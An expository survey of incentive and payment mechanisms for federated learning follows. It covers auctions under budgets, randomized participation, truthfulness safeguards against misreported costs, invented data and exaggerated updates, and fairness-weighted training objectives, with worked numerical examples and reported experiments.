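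In the model, the organiser offers each group a menu that gives, for every cost a member might report, a payment and the probability that the organiser will buy that member's data. The participation level that the organiser wants from a group determines a cost threshold, and members join if their costs are no higher than the threshold. To keep reports honest, the probability of buying a member's data must never rise with the reported cost within a group.

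Because the organiser pays only those it selects, it can make an offer that everybody would accept and then draw lots. In the two-group example, offers of 1 to A and 3 to B would attract everyone, but paying them all would cost 140. The organiser could instead pay one person in seven, drawn at random. It would get data from 14.3 people instead of 37.8, but they would come from every cost level in both groups. An estimate from their data would be unbiased (right on average) but vary more from one draw to the next. Liao and colleagues let the organiser choose how to weigh bias against variance, and they assume the worst possible relationship between costs and data.

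People who stay out of the data-buying scheme can still lose privacy, because the data of similar people who joined reveals something about them. Refusing therefore protects them less than it seems to, and the buyer can get their data without fully compensating them for what they lose by sharing it. A low payment to a group therefore doesn't show that its members lose little.

### Paying for the chance of joining a round

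Training usually takes many rounds, so costly contributors can join some of them instead of staying out. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023) let each contributor *n* choose its probability $q_n$ of joining any given round. The organiser sets a price $P_n$ for each contributor and pays that contributor $P_n q_n$. Taking part costs the contributor $c_n q_n^2$, so each increase in participation costs more than the last. A contributor with no interest in the model itself does best by choosing $q_n = P_n/(2c_n)$.

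Under plain averaging, contributors who seldom joined would have little influence on the model. Luo and colleagues correct for this by dividing each contributor's weight by its probability of joining:

$$w^{r+1} = w^r + \sum_{n \in S^r} \frac{a_n}{q_n}\,\big(w_n^{r+1} - w^r\big).$$

Here $w^r$ is the shared model in round *r*, $S^r$ is the set of contributors who join that round, $w_n^{r+1}$ is the version that contributor *n* sends back, and $a_n$ is *n*'s share of all the data. If a contributor joins a quarter of the rounds, its updates count four times as much, so the expected result of each round is the same as if everyone had joined.

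The correction makes training less steady, because a few heavily weighted updates can push the model around. Luo and colleagues prove that the extra error from partial participation is at most proportional to

$$\sum_n \frac{(1-q_n)\,a_n^2 G_n^2}{q_n},$$

where $G_n$ limits how strongly *n*'s data can pull on the model in one step. The proof covers simple models whose error has a single lowest point, which excludes most neural networks. The sum grows without limit if any contributor's probability approaches zero, so the organiser has to keep everyone involved to some extent.

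Minimising this sum within the budget gives, for contributors with no interest in the model who join some but not all rounds,

$$q_n \propto \Big(\frac{a_n^2 G_n^2}{c_n}\Big)^{1/3}, \qquad P_n \propto \big(c_n^2\, a_n^2 G_n^2\big)^{1/3}.$$

If two contributors have similar data but one has eight times the other's cost, the higher-cost contributor joins half as often. Its price is four times as high, so it receives twice as much in total.

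To apply this rule to the two groups, let $c_n$ be 0.5 for members of A and 1.5 for members of B. Each member's chance of joining then responds to the price exactly as the share of joiners did before. With equally useful data and a budget of 20, members of A join 43% of rounds and members of B join 30%. B's rate is almost twice what it was under one payment for all, because very low participation raises the error bound especially sharply. On average, each group has the same influence on the model as if everyone had always joined.

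Luo and colleagues show that the more a contributor values an improvement in the model for its own use, the less the organiser pays it, and that above a certain value the contributor has to pay the organiser. In one test with 40 contributors, none paid when they placed no value on the model, three paid at a moderate average value, and five paid at a much higher one. Those who value the model most may well have little data of their own, so the rule can take money from groups with little data and give it to groups with more. The rule probably overstates what contributors would agree to pay, because it bases each contributor's choice on the same error bound, which implies that the model fails if that contributor never joins. In practice, one of 40 contributors could often leave with little effect.

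In the tests, a laptop acted as the organiser and 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers) acted as contributors. The contributors differed in their costs and in the amount and kind of data they had. The table shows the average time training took to reach a target accuracy with the same budget.

| Task | Prices from the rule | Prices in proportion to data size | One price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
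| Artificial data | **668 s** | 759 s | 871 s |
| Handwritten digits | **411 s** | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Handwritten letters | **1,412 s** | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

In all three tasks, the contributors' total utility was also higher under the rule than under either alternative. Whether contributors with high costs also gained cannot be determined from the totals. The organiser also knew every contributor's cost and how much each valued the model, which is a demanding assumption when the price depends on both.

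### Auctions within a budget

An organiser that doesn't know contributors' costs can hold a reverse auction, in which contributors state the payment they want and the organiser chooses among them. A well-known version for a buyer with a fixed budget is the proportional-share rule, which Yaron Singer introduced in 2010. *Online Auction-Based Incentive Mechanism Design for Horizontal Federated Learning with Budget Constraint* (Zhang, Wu and Pan, 2022) combines this rule with a reputation score that reflects the quality of each contributor's past work.

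The organiser ranks contributors by their bid per unit of reputation, from lowest to highest. It goes down the list and accepts each one whose bid is no higher than its share of the budget, if the budget were split in proportion to reputation among everyone accepted so far. Let *k* be the last contributor accepted, $b_i$ a bid (not the value of a joiner, as before), $R_i$ a reputation, *M* the budget and *S* the set of winners. Every winner receives its reputation multiplied by

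$$\rho = \min\left\{\frac{M}{\sum_{i\in S} R_i},\ \frac{b_{k+1}}{R_{k+1}}\right\}.$$

Suppose four contributors with equal reputations bid 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the budget is 12. The organiser accepts the bid of 2, which is below the full budget, and the bid of 3, which is below half of it. It rejects the bid of 5 because a third of the budget is 4. Both winners receive 5, the lowest losing bid. This payment rule leaves 2 unspent, but it gives winners no reason to exaggerate their bids. A winner's own bid affects whether it wins, not how much it receives.

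With equal reputations, the two-group example gives the same result as a single payment for everyone. The price is 20/41.6 = 0.48, and the auction brings in 48% of A and 16% of B without the organiser needing to know how costs are distributed. If members of B had three times the reputation of members of A, they would be paid 1.13 and members of A 0.38, and the two groups would participate at equal rates. The auction pays in proportion to reputation and the welfare rule pays in proportion to a joiner's value, so the auction gives the best division if reputation measures that value. But a score for careful work won't normally reflect how unusual a contributor's data is, so a costly group with valuable data and an ordinary reputation would still have only 16% of its members join.

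Zhang and colleagues extended the rule to contributors who arrive during training. The organiser first holds the ordinary auction with part of the budget, 35% in their tests. From then on, it divides everyone who has arrived into two random halves and uses the bids in each half to set the price for the other, so bidders can't influence their own price. Those who bid at or below the price join for all the remaining rounds if their half still has enough money. Those already chosen receive more if the price rises. Total payments never exceed the budget, and no winner receives less than its bid. Reporting costs and arrival times truthfully is a bidder's best choice only while there is enough money left.

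In one experiment, 15 of 30 contributors had correctly labelled images, and the labels of the others were 10%, 40% or 70% accurate. Contributors with better data asked for more, from 0.40 to 0.60 per round if all their labels were correct and from 0.10 to 0.30 if only 10% were. Of the contributors selected by the online auction, 100% had fully correct labels when the images were handwritten digits and 94% when they were pictures of clothing. The share was 33% when the organiser took the lowest bids. The model trained through the online auction had an average error close to that of the model from the best auction held entirely in advance.

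These contributors took part despite their high costs because their quality rose faster than their price. But the experiment gave everyone the same kind of data, so it does not show what happens to a group whose costs are high because its data is hard to collect. Such a group may also join late, like the hospitals that first have to standardise their records. It would then be paid for fewer rounds, and the budget might already be spent.

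### Several buyers and limits on each group

An organiser may want to limit how many contributors it takes from one group because their data is similar or because they share a congested wireless channel. *CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) studies auctions in which several organisers, each with a budget and a model to train, hire from the same pool of contributors. Each organiser has a cap on how many contributors it can take from each group, and a contributor can work for at most one organiser.

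If the organisers pool their budgets, the auction resembles the proportional-share rule. It ranks contributors by bid per unit of reputation and considers them in order. At each step, it calculates the highest total reputation that the organisers could hire from the contributors considered so far without breaking a cap. This is a maximum-flow problem, which computers can solve quickly. The auction stops when paying for that total at the current bid per unit would exceed the pooled budget.

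If the budgets are separate, the auction sets the lowest price at which the organisers can fill every place they can afford within their caps, using only contributors who bid no more than that price. An organiser with a budget of 60 can afford six places at a price of 10, or seven at 8.50. This works for contributors with similar reputations, so the full method sorts contributors into reputation classes, runs the auction for each class, and puts one result, chosen at random, into effect. Everyone in the other classes gets nothing.

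Liu and colleagues prove that both versions keep to the budgets, never pay a winner less than its cost, and make honest bidding the best choice. They prove weaker guarantees about how much the organisers get for their money. With pooled budgets and equal reputations, the total reputation hired is at least a third of what an organiser who knew all the costs could get. If the best contributor has five times the reputation of the worst, the guarantee falls to a seventh. With separate budgets and the settings used in the experiments, the guarantee is at best a thirtieth on average.

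A cap on a low-cost group does surprisingly little for a high-cost one. Suppose that a single organiser in the two-group example may take at most 30 members of A. The price rises until the budget runs out:

$$p\,\Big(30 + \frac{20p}{3}\Big) = 20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.59.$$

Participation in B rises only from 16% to 20%, or from 3.2 people to 3.9. Most of the money saved by hiring fewer members of A goes to paying the remaining ones more. By offering 0.38 to members of A and 1.13 to members of B, the organiser could have recruited about 30 people from A and 7.6 from B for the same money.

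In the experiments, 120 simulated contributors had images with labels of varying accuracy, and those with better labels asked for higher payments. Liu and colleagues compared their auctions with random prices and with an earlier single-buyer auction, adapted by assigning its winners to organisers at random. With two organisers and pooled budgets, their auction reached about the same accuracy as the earlier one on pictures of clothing (79.7% against 79.6%). The difference was much larger with twelve organisers and the CIFAR-10 photographs, as the table shows.

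| Budgets | CARE | Adapted earlier auction | Random prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | **52.3%** | 31.6% | 23.2% |
| Separate | **51.4%** | 34.1% | 23.8% |

Pooling the budgets made little difference to accuracy. The main advantage seems to come from matching contributors to organisers well, which matters more when there are many organisers and caps to satisfy. Liu and colleagues assigned contributors to groups at random, so no group was costlier than another, and the experiments can't show whether costly groups gain or lose.

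### Spreading the budget over rounds

An organiser that pays by the round also has to decide how much to spend on each. Hiring more contributors improves the model faster but uses up the budget sooner. *BARA* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that learns during training how many contributors to hire per round. It works alongside an existing auction, which ranks contributors by quality divided by bid and hires that number from the top.

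In each of the first 40 rounds, the organiser hires a random number of contributors and records how much accuracy improves. It then fits curves to these records to estimate the improvements that other numbers would have produced. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses these estimates to predict the final accuracy for each possible number of hires and the uncertainty of each prediction. In every later round, the organiser chooses the number with the highest sum of predicted accuracy and a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries promising numbers it knows little about. Earlier theory guarantees that such a search approaches the best number under certain conditions. In the experiments, the choice settled soon after round 40.

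Yang and colleagues gave each of 20 simulated contributors two batches of images, sorted so that most contributors had only one or two kinds of image. The budget was 1,500 for up to 200 rounds. They added their method to two existing auctions that had divided the budget evenly between rounds.

| Auction | Task | Even spending | With BARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR | Handwritten digits | 84.9% | 87.6% |
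| FAIR | Clothing | 74.9% | 77.7% |
| FAIR | Photographs, 10 classes | 54.6% | 57.6% |
| FAIR | Photographs, 100 classes | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| FL-Market | Handwritten digits | 57.5% | 62.3% |
| FL-Market | Clothing | 58.2% | 64.2% |

These gains are worthwhile for an organiser, since they require no extra money. FL-Market starts from lower accuracy because its contributors add noise to protect their privacy.

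Costly groups remain at the bottom of the ranking in every round. If the organiser in the two-group example spread its 20 evenly over four rounds, the single payment would fall to 0.24. Each round would bring in 20.8 people, for a total of 83 contributions, twice as many as in a single round. But if costs stayed the same, the same 24% of A and 8% of B would contribute each time, and B would be represented by one or two people. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues drew new bids for every round, so a contributor who was expensive in one round could be cheap in the next. With stable costs, some contributors might never be hired, and the model might get almost no training on the kinds of image that only they had.

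### Unequal participation in public services

Federated learning has produced little evidence on how real groups respond to offers, but cities have run comparable systems for years. *Heterogeneous participation and allocation skews* (Garg, 2025) reviews public services that rely on people to volunteer information or preferences. Participating is usually free but takes time and knowledge, and better-off people tend to participate more.

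Residents of New York can report problems such as fallen trees to the city. Few reports from a neighbourhood could mean few problems or few people reporting them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) separates the two explanations by estimating how long residents take to report an incident, which is possible because several people often report the same one. In about a million reports from New York and Chicago, some neighbourhoods reported similar incidents three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where incomes were higher and where more residents had degrees or were white. A federated learning organiser that receives little data from a group likewise can't tell from that alone whether the group has little to offer.

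New York also used to let residents request new street trees. Garg compared requests across the city from 2015 to 2024. After accounting for population, requests were more common in higher-income areas and less common where heat is most dangerous. This resembles offering everyone the same payment when joiners from B are worth more, because the people the service could help most were less likely to take part. The city now plants on a schedule that puts the most heat-vulnerable neighbourhoods first.

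Garg would rather keep the residents' information. The city could decide how many trees each neighbourhood gets, then let residents influence where they are planted. New York already does something similar when residents vote on local projects, with a separate budget for each council district. A federated organiser could likewise hold a separate auction for each group. With budgets of 16 for A and 4 for B, the auctions would bring in 45% of A and 26% of B, and members of A could not outbid members of B. This approach works less well if participation also varies within a group. Garg's council district, for example, includes both wealthy and low-income areas.

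Another option is to correct for unequal participation afterwards. Luo and colleagues do this by giving more weight to contributors who rarely join. Garg warns that joiners may differ from non-joiners in unrecorded ways. Luo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every contributor joins some rounds. If part of a group never joins, giving the rest more weight increases the influence of members who find it easier to join, and they may not resemble those who never do.

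Making it easier to take part has a limited effect. Becker Friedman Institute's *Who Chooses and Who Benefits* reports that better information and cheaper travel modestly increased the number of families taking part in school choice, but the same kinds of family continued to opt in. Requiring all families to submit preferences had the largest effect. A federated organiser can rarely require anyone to take part, but it can reduce the work involved. Feeding America distributes food to food banks through an auction, and large food banks had staff to handle the bidding while small ones did not. It let small food banks describe their needs in broad terms to one of its employees, who would bid for them. A federated auction could offer small clinics the same help, particularly if they would otherwise have to work out a new bid for every round.

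## When contributors can misreport costs or data

Most reward rules depend on information that only the contributors have. A hospital can overstate what its records cost to prepare, send made-up records, or exaggerate the updates it sends during training. The organiser can remove much of the gain from such misreporting, but the safeguards have drawbacks, often for honest contributors.

### Hidden costs

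The payments in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* work only if the organiser knows what a sample costs. The organiser can estimate the cost of electricity fairly well, but not how much a contributor minds losing privacy. In *JSAM* (2026), the organiser has to use its payments to get contributors to reveal this sensitivity.

Suppose some contributors have a cost of 2 and others a cost of 5, and the organiser wants them all. It has to pay 5 to anyone who reports a cost of 5, so the low-cost contributors can get 5 too by claiming the higher cost. The organiser therefore has to pay everyone 5, unless it makes the high-cost offer worse, for example by sometimes turning away contributors who report 5. If it pays everyone 5, each low-cost contributor gains 3, while the high-cost contributors only cover their costs.

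In the earlier example with a budget of 20, paying everyone 0.48 attracted 41.6 people, and half the budget was gain to them beyond their costs. If the organiser could see each person's cost and pay exactly that amount, the same budget would attract everyone with a cost below 0.68, or 58.9 people. Hidden costs therefore reduce participation by 29% in both groups. The low-cost members who still join are better off when costs are hidden, because an organiser that paid only their costs would leave them with no gain.

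Like the earlier fixed-budget auctions, the next one keeps contributors from influencing their own payment. Suppose an organiser needs two of three hospitals with equally useful data. The organiser accepts the two lowest bids and pays each winner the most it could have bid and still won.

| Hospital | Cost and honest bid | Highest winning bid | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
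| B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Hospital A gains nothing by bidding 6, because C's bid sets its payment, and it would lose the auction if it bid 8. Hospital C could win by bidding 3, but it would be paid 4 and make a loss of 3. The organiser pays 14 for work that costs the hospitals 6. If C stayed out, the organiser would need both A and B, and each could set its own price.

*Incentivized Truthful Communication for Federated Bandits* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of payment for contributors with unequal data. In a bandit problem, a system repeatedly chooses among options, such as articles to recommend, and learns from the results. Contributors learn faster if they pool their results, but each exchange costs them something. The organiser wants the cheapest set of contributors who together hold a given share of everyone's information.

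Finding that set exactly is NP-hard, so their system, Truth-FedBan, approximates it. It starts with a small limit on total reported costs and adds contributors in order of information per unit of cost. If the result is not informative enough, it raises the limit and tries again. Wei and colleagues prove that a contributor who wins with one reported cost would also win with any lower one. Each contributor therefore has a cut-off, the highest cost it could report and still win, which depends only on the others' reports. Winners are paid their cut-off, so a false report can change a contributor's outcome only by making it win at a loss or miss a payment that would have exceeded its cost.

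In simulations with 25 contributors, a contributor gained nothing by misreporting its costs when the others were honest. But when many overstated their costs at once, the cut-offs rose and the organiser paid more. The guarantee also covers only one exchange at a time, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a contributor could keep overstating its costs until its unshared results became indispensable.

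An indispensable contributor has no cut-off, so it can demand any price. The organiser can avoid this by lowering its information requirement until no single contributor is indispensable. A group that is the only source of some kind of data can therefore charge a high price unless the organiser decides to do without its data.

### Copied, invented and noisy data

If the organiser rewards contributors for the amount of data they send, they can increase their reward by sending copies. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (Sim, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that duplicates can also raise a dataset's score under a more sophisticated measure, the information measure that Sim, Zhang and colleagues used in 2020. A contributor can also add noise to the data it sends, to protect its privacy or to keep others from benefiting, and keep a clean copy.

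Clinton, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents*, explain how inventing data can pay even if the contributor wants an accurate result. Suppose that three hospitals agree to pool 100 measurements each and share the average. Two of them send real measurements that average 20, and the third sends 100 invented numbers that average 50. The organiser reports an average of 30. The third hospital knows what it invented, so it can recover the right answer:

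$$\frac{300 \times 30 - 100 \times 50}{200} = 20.$$

It has saved the cost of 100 measurements, and the other two have the wrong average.

The organiser doesn't know the true average, but it can compare each submission with the others. Under the rule that Clinton and colleagues propose, no money changes hands. The organiser takes a sample of the other contributors' data and compares its average, $\bar z_i$, with the average of contributor *i*'s submission, $\bar y_i$. Before using the rest of the others' data to calculate *i*'s estimate, it adds random noise with variance

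$$\eta_i^2 = \alpha_i^2\,(\bar y_i - \bar z_i)^2.$$

Collecting more measurements and reporting them honestly brings the two averages closer on average, so *i* gets a better estimate. The organiser sets $\alpha_i$ so that collecting the agreed amount and reporting it honestly is *i*'s best choice if the others do the same. A rule that made honesty best whatever the others did would be much less useful, because Clinton and colleagues prove that under any such rule, each contributor's error and costs would add up to at least half of what they would be if it worked alone, however many others joined.

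Checking data also affects who has to collect it. Total error and cost would be lowest if the lowest-cost contributor collected everything. But with ten contributors and one kind of data, that contributor's combined error and costs would be 74% higher than if it worked alone, and the organiser would have no other data to check that contributor's data against. The rule therefore sometimes assigns more collection to high-cost contributors than would otherwise be efficient.

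If sharing each kind of data separately would leave everyone at least as well off as working alone, the total of errors and costs is at most eight times the lowest total achievable without making anyone worse off than they would be alone. Otherwise, this factor can grow with the square root of the number of contributors, and no other rule can avoid that in the worst case. Comparing contributors' data doesn't work if only one of them collects any. *Incentivizing Truthful Data Contributions in a Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that such a contributor could submit invented numbers and expect the same payment.

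*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) developed a test that also works for text and images. If each record is a single number, the organiser picks one of the other contributors' records at random and calculates the share of their remaining records that lie below it. The organiser then predicts this share from the contributor's submission, and the contributor's penalty is the squared error of the prediction. More honest data gives a better prediction. For text and images, the organiser applies the test to numerical features of each record. In experiments, contributors who padded their data with the output of image generators or language models received larger penalties than honest contributors.

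Such tests assume that contributors draw their data from the same population. Suppose a hospital submits 100 blood-pressure readings with a standard deviation of 10, and the organiser compares them with 100 readings from elsewhere. If the patients are alike, the expected squared gap between the averages is 2. If the hospital's patients really average 5 points higher, the expected squared gap is 27, so the noise variance in the rule for averages would be 13.5 times as high. Collecting more readings would hardly help, because the difference of 5 would remain, but the hospital could do better by inventing readings that matched everyone else's.

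### Paying for improvements in the model

Agreement tests can also reward duplicates. If ten contributors send the same records, they agree perfectly, and the organiser pays all ten. Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings, in *Budget-bounded Incentives for Federated Learning*, instead propose paying for *influence*, the amount by which a contribution reduces the model's error on test data:

$$\text{payment}_i = \alpha\,\big(R_{\text{without } i} - R_{\text{with } i}\big).$$

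Here *R* is the error and α is the same for everyone. The expected payment for redundant or random data is zero. Total payments are proportional to the total fall in error, so the organiser can tie its spending to how much it values the model.

Influence usually falls quickly as data accumulates. If the error is $1/n$ after *n* examples, going from 100 to 200 examples reduces it by 0.005, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 reduces it by only about 0.00009, so the payment for the same amount of data is 55 times lower. Contributors therefore have no reason to hold data back hoping for a better price, but those who join late lose most of the reward they would have earned by joining early.

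Richardson and colleagues prove that if the organiser has its own honest test data, contributors do best either to be honest or to stay out. The proof assumes that contributors know nothing in advance about the true pattern in the data or the organiser's model. If the test data also comes from contributors, honesty is still an equilibrium, but it may not be the best choice when others lie. For example, if everyone else sends data that fits the same false pattern, a contributor with real data would earn more by copying that pattern. When true and false data are equally easy to learn from, honest reporting remains best as long as less than half of the test data is false.

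A group missing from the test data has a similar problem even if nobody lies. Its data may improve the model only for people like its members, and the organiser would not measure that improvement.

Influence payments also depend on who contributes first. Sim, Fan and colleagues avoid this with the Shapley value, which they calculate using a test set that contributors can't see. They define the value of a dataset *D* as

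$$v(D) = \log p(T \mid D) - \log p(T),$$

where *T* is the hidden test data and *p* its probability under the model. The value is high if learning from *D* makes the model expect what actually appears in the test data. Duplicates tend to make the model too confident, which counts against it when it is wrong. Sim, Fan and colleagues prove that contributors expect the highest reward from honest data if the others are honest.

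In one artificial example, the first contributor has 400 records, the second has 300 different ones, and the third has 250 copied from the first. If the organiser valued each dataset separately, the third contributor would earn slightly more than the second (0.135 compared with 0.131). With Shapley values, the third earns less than the second (0.042 compared with 0.049), because its data adds little to what the first contributor already provides.

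Sim and colleagues tested several kinds of dishonesty, including withholding half the data, changing labels and submitting three copies of every record. Honest contributors earned the most in tests on artificial data, heart-disease records and power-plant measurements, as long as the test data wasn't too noisy. A limited budget weakened the incentive to be honest. In one test with a cap on rewards, honest data and tripled data both reached the cap, so honesty was no longer the only best choice.

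An organiser without test data can set aside part of each contributor's data and use it to score the other contributors. In the experiments with this method, however, one contributor's false labels lowered the rewards of the two honest contributors.

The method disadvantages contributors with unusual data less than agreement tests do, because they can declare in advance how their data differ. For example, if one contributor's house prices are higher than the others' by a constant amount, the model can include that difference. This helps only contributors who know how their data differ. The method also requires everyone to agree on a Bayesian model. Sim and colleagues leave truthfulness in federated learning to future work.

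### Exaggerated updates

A contributor with real data can still pull the model towards its own needs by exaggerating the updates it sends. Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, give an example of a model with a single parameter, *x*. The errors of the four contributors are

$$x^2, \quad (x-1)^2+1, \quad 3(x-2)^2+2, \quad (x-0.5)^2+3.$$

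The average error is lowest at *x* = 1.25, but contributor 1 prefers 0. If contributor 1 triples every update it sends, training ends at about 0.94 instead of 1.25.

To prevent this, Chakarov and colleagues charge each contributor in every round for the size of its update, $m_i$, relative to the others':

$$\text{charge}_i = C\Big(\lVert m_i\rVert^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j\rVert^2\Big).$$

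The charges sum to zero, so contributors with small updates receive what the others pay. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for a round at *x* = 1.25 in which everyone is honest.

| Contributor | Error if all are honest | Error if 1 exaggerates | Charge if all are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.56 | 0.88 | −1.33 *C* |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.00 | −9.33 *C* |
| 3 | 3.69 | 5.39 | 17.33 *C* |
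| 4 | 3.56 | 3.19 | −6.67 *C* |
| Total | 9.88 | 10.46 | 0 |

If contributor 1 tripled its update in that round, it would pay 48.67 *C* instead of receiving 1.33 *C*. But when everyone is honest, contributor 3 makes all the payments, even though it is the one exaggeration would harm. Its updates are large because the shared model fits its data worst. Chakarov and colleagues prove an upper limit on these payments. The limit rises with the differences between contributors' data and, if those differences stay fixed, falls as more contributors join.

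They also prove that if the others are honest, a contributor's best choice is close to honesty, and being honest gives it close to its highest utility. The theory assumes that the model's error has a single lowest point and that contributors can enlarge their updates or add noise to them, but not shrink them. Someone who sent an empty update would receive money under the formula, so the organiser would need a separate check for free-riding.

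In experiments, one of three simulated contributors exaggerated its updates by a factor of up to three. Without payments, this raised its utility when the task was to recognise handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset) or predict the next letter in Shakespeare. Large enough payments removed the gain. On Twitter messages, exaggeration brought little benefit even without payments.

Exaggerating updates has the most effect in small federations. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated the long-run effect for contributors who estimate a shared average. If one of four contributors triples its updates, the squared distance between the shared estimate and that contributor's own average falls by 56%. With a hundred contributors, it falls by only 4%. Chen and Wang argue that under earlier payment rules for federated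 learning, the total gain from manipulation can grow without limit as training continues. Their own rule keeps this gain finite and balances the budget without a central organiser.

### Getting contributors to use all their data

Contributors can also send honest updates but train on only part of their data. *Incentivize Contribution and Learn Parameters Too* (Doshi, Kesari and colleagues, 2025) first studies a mechanism, UPBReD, that lets contributors choose how much data to use. In each round, every contributor raises or lowers this amount to increase its own utility, while the organiser averages the updates as usual. Under certain conditions, the amounts and the model settle at a Nash equilibrium, where contributors may still hold back data.

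Doshi and colleagues give an example with two contributors, who can each use up to 5 units of data, at a cost of 0.04 per unit for the first and 0.02 for the second. The first uses none and the second uses all 5, for a total benefit of 1.8. If both used all their data and got the best model, the benefit would be 2. The paper's welfare calculation doesn't subtract the cost of data. Subtracting it gives a welfare of 1.7 in both cases, because the extra data adds 0.2 to both the benefit and the cost.

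Their second mechanism, 2P-UPBReD, gets everyone to use all their data before training starts. Contributor *i* receives

$$p_i = \beta\Big(s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s_j\Big),$$

where $s_i$ is its amount of data. If β is high enough to outweigh the cost of another unit and any loss of benefit from adding it, contributors keep adding data until they have no more. The payments sum to zero, and everyone gets the same model.

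Contributors with little data therefore pay those with more, even when they have contributed all their data. In one FEMNIST test, ten contributors had between 251 and 393 images on average, and β was 2. Under the formula, the smallest contributor would pay about 219 and the largest would receive about 97. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the smallest contributor would do better by joining than by training alone.

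The formula also relies on contributors to report their amounts honestly, even though it pays them more if they claim more. Doshi and colleagues designed a version called T-UPBReD with different payments, intended to make honest reporting each contributor's best choice if the others are honest. Each contributor receives the sum of the benefits that the others report, minus an amount that its own report can't affect, so it has an interest in the total benefit. The organiser also fines contributors whose stated benefit is inconsistent with their other reports.

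These payments don't generally sum to zero, so adding them to 2P-UPBReD would break its budget balance. Doshi and colleagues cite a 1979 result by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont that no rule can combine budget balance, truthfulness and the best outcome. An organiser with no outside money therefore has to either rely on some reports it can't verify or settle for a worse outcome.

In tests on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Twitter data, 2P-UPBReD achieved about the same total benefit as federated averaging with everyone's full data, in nearly the same time. It did better than UPBReD in nearly every run, by less than 0.1% of the total on Twitter, at most about 3% on CIFAR-10, and much more on FEMNIST. These totals again leave out the cost of data, so they don't show that using all of it was worthwhile.

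Doshi and colleagues also tested a safeguard against false updates that needs no payments. For each parameter, the organiser discards the highest and lowest proposed changes and averages the rest. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, this kept the total benefit close to its level without false updates when up to 20% of contributors sent them. But an honest contributor with unusual data may also propose extreme changes. The organiser would then discard much of what that contributor's data could add to the model, and under 2P-UPBReD the contributor would still have to pay if it had less data than the others.

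## Giving groups more weight in training and rewarding rare data

An organiser can give a group more weight in training than its share of the data would give it, rather than discarding its unusual updates. The shared model then suits that group better, even if nobody's payment changes. The organiser can also favour a group with unusual data by counting that data for more when measuring contributions.

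### Three training objectives

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise some overall measure of error, and the choice of measure determines how much each group counts. Let $f_i(\theta)$ be the average error on group *i*'s data and $p_i$ the group's share of all the data. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, compare several objectives, including these three:

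- The *weighted average*, $\sum_i p_i f_i(\theta)$, is the one that federated averaging tries to minimise.
- The *worst-group* objective, $\max_i f_i(\theta)$, considers only the group with the largest error. Mehryar Mohri, Gary Sivek and Ananda Theertha Suresh proposed it in 2019 as agnostic federated learning.
- *Proportional fairness* minimises $-\sum_i p_i \log\big(M - f_i(\theta)\big)$. It treats $M - f_i$ as the group's utility, where *M* is a number that the organiser sets above the errors it expects.

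Leaving costs aside, they correspond to maximising the sum of utilities, the lowest utility and the (weighted) product.

Suppose that the model has a single parameter, *x*. Group A has 80% of the data and an error of $x^2$, so it would like *x* to be 0. Group B has the other 20% and an error of $(1-x)^2$, so it would like *x* to be 1. The weighted average, $0.8x^2 + 0.2(1-x)^2$, is lowest at *x* = 0.2. The worst-group objective makes the two errors equal, at *x* = 0.5. Proportional fairness has the same effect as a weighted average in which each group's weight is proportional to

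$$\frac{p_i}{M - f_i},$$

so a group counts for more if its error is large. If *M* is 1, training settles at *x* ≈ 0.305, where B has 30% of the weight. In the table, utility is 1 minus the error.

| Objective | Weight of B | Utility of A | Utility of B | Average over all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 20% | 0.96 | 0.36 | **0.84** |
| Proportional fairness | 30% | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
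| Worst-group | 50% | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.75 |

Proportional fairness is based on percentage changes in utility. Moving from its solution to the weighted average would raise A's utility by 6% and lower B's by 30%. Weighted by data, of which A has four times as much, that is an average loss of 1.4%. Moving to the worst-group solution would mean an average loss of 4.8%. A higher *M* brings the model closer to the weighted average. If *M* is 2, B's weight is only 25%.

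### Weights that keep both groups

A group that the model serves better has more reason to join, but in this example A loses whenever B gains. Suppose that neither group's members have enough data to train a good model alone, so a member of A could reach a utility of only 0.85 that way, and a member of B 0.45. B's members would then leave under the weighted average, and A's members would leave under the worst-group objective. Proportional fairness keeps both groups if *M* is 1, but loses B if *M* is 2. Any weight for B between 26% and 39% would keep both groups, so an organiser that knows what members could achieve alone can choose the weights directly.

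Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, developed a method for encouraging participation without payments. It is meant for organisations that accept the shared model only if it beats their own on records they have held back. The organiser tells each contributor how much weight its last update received. The contributor subtracts that update from the shared model, then adds it back at different weights and measures the accuracy at each. It sends the organiser the resulting curve and the lowest accuracy it will accept.

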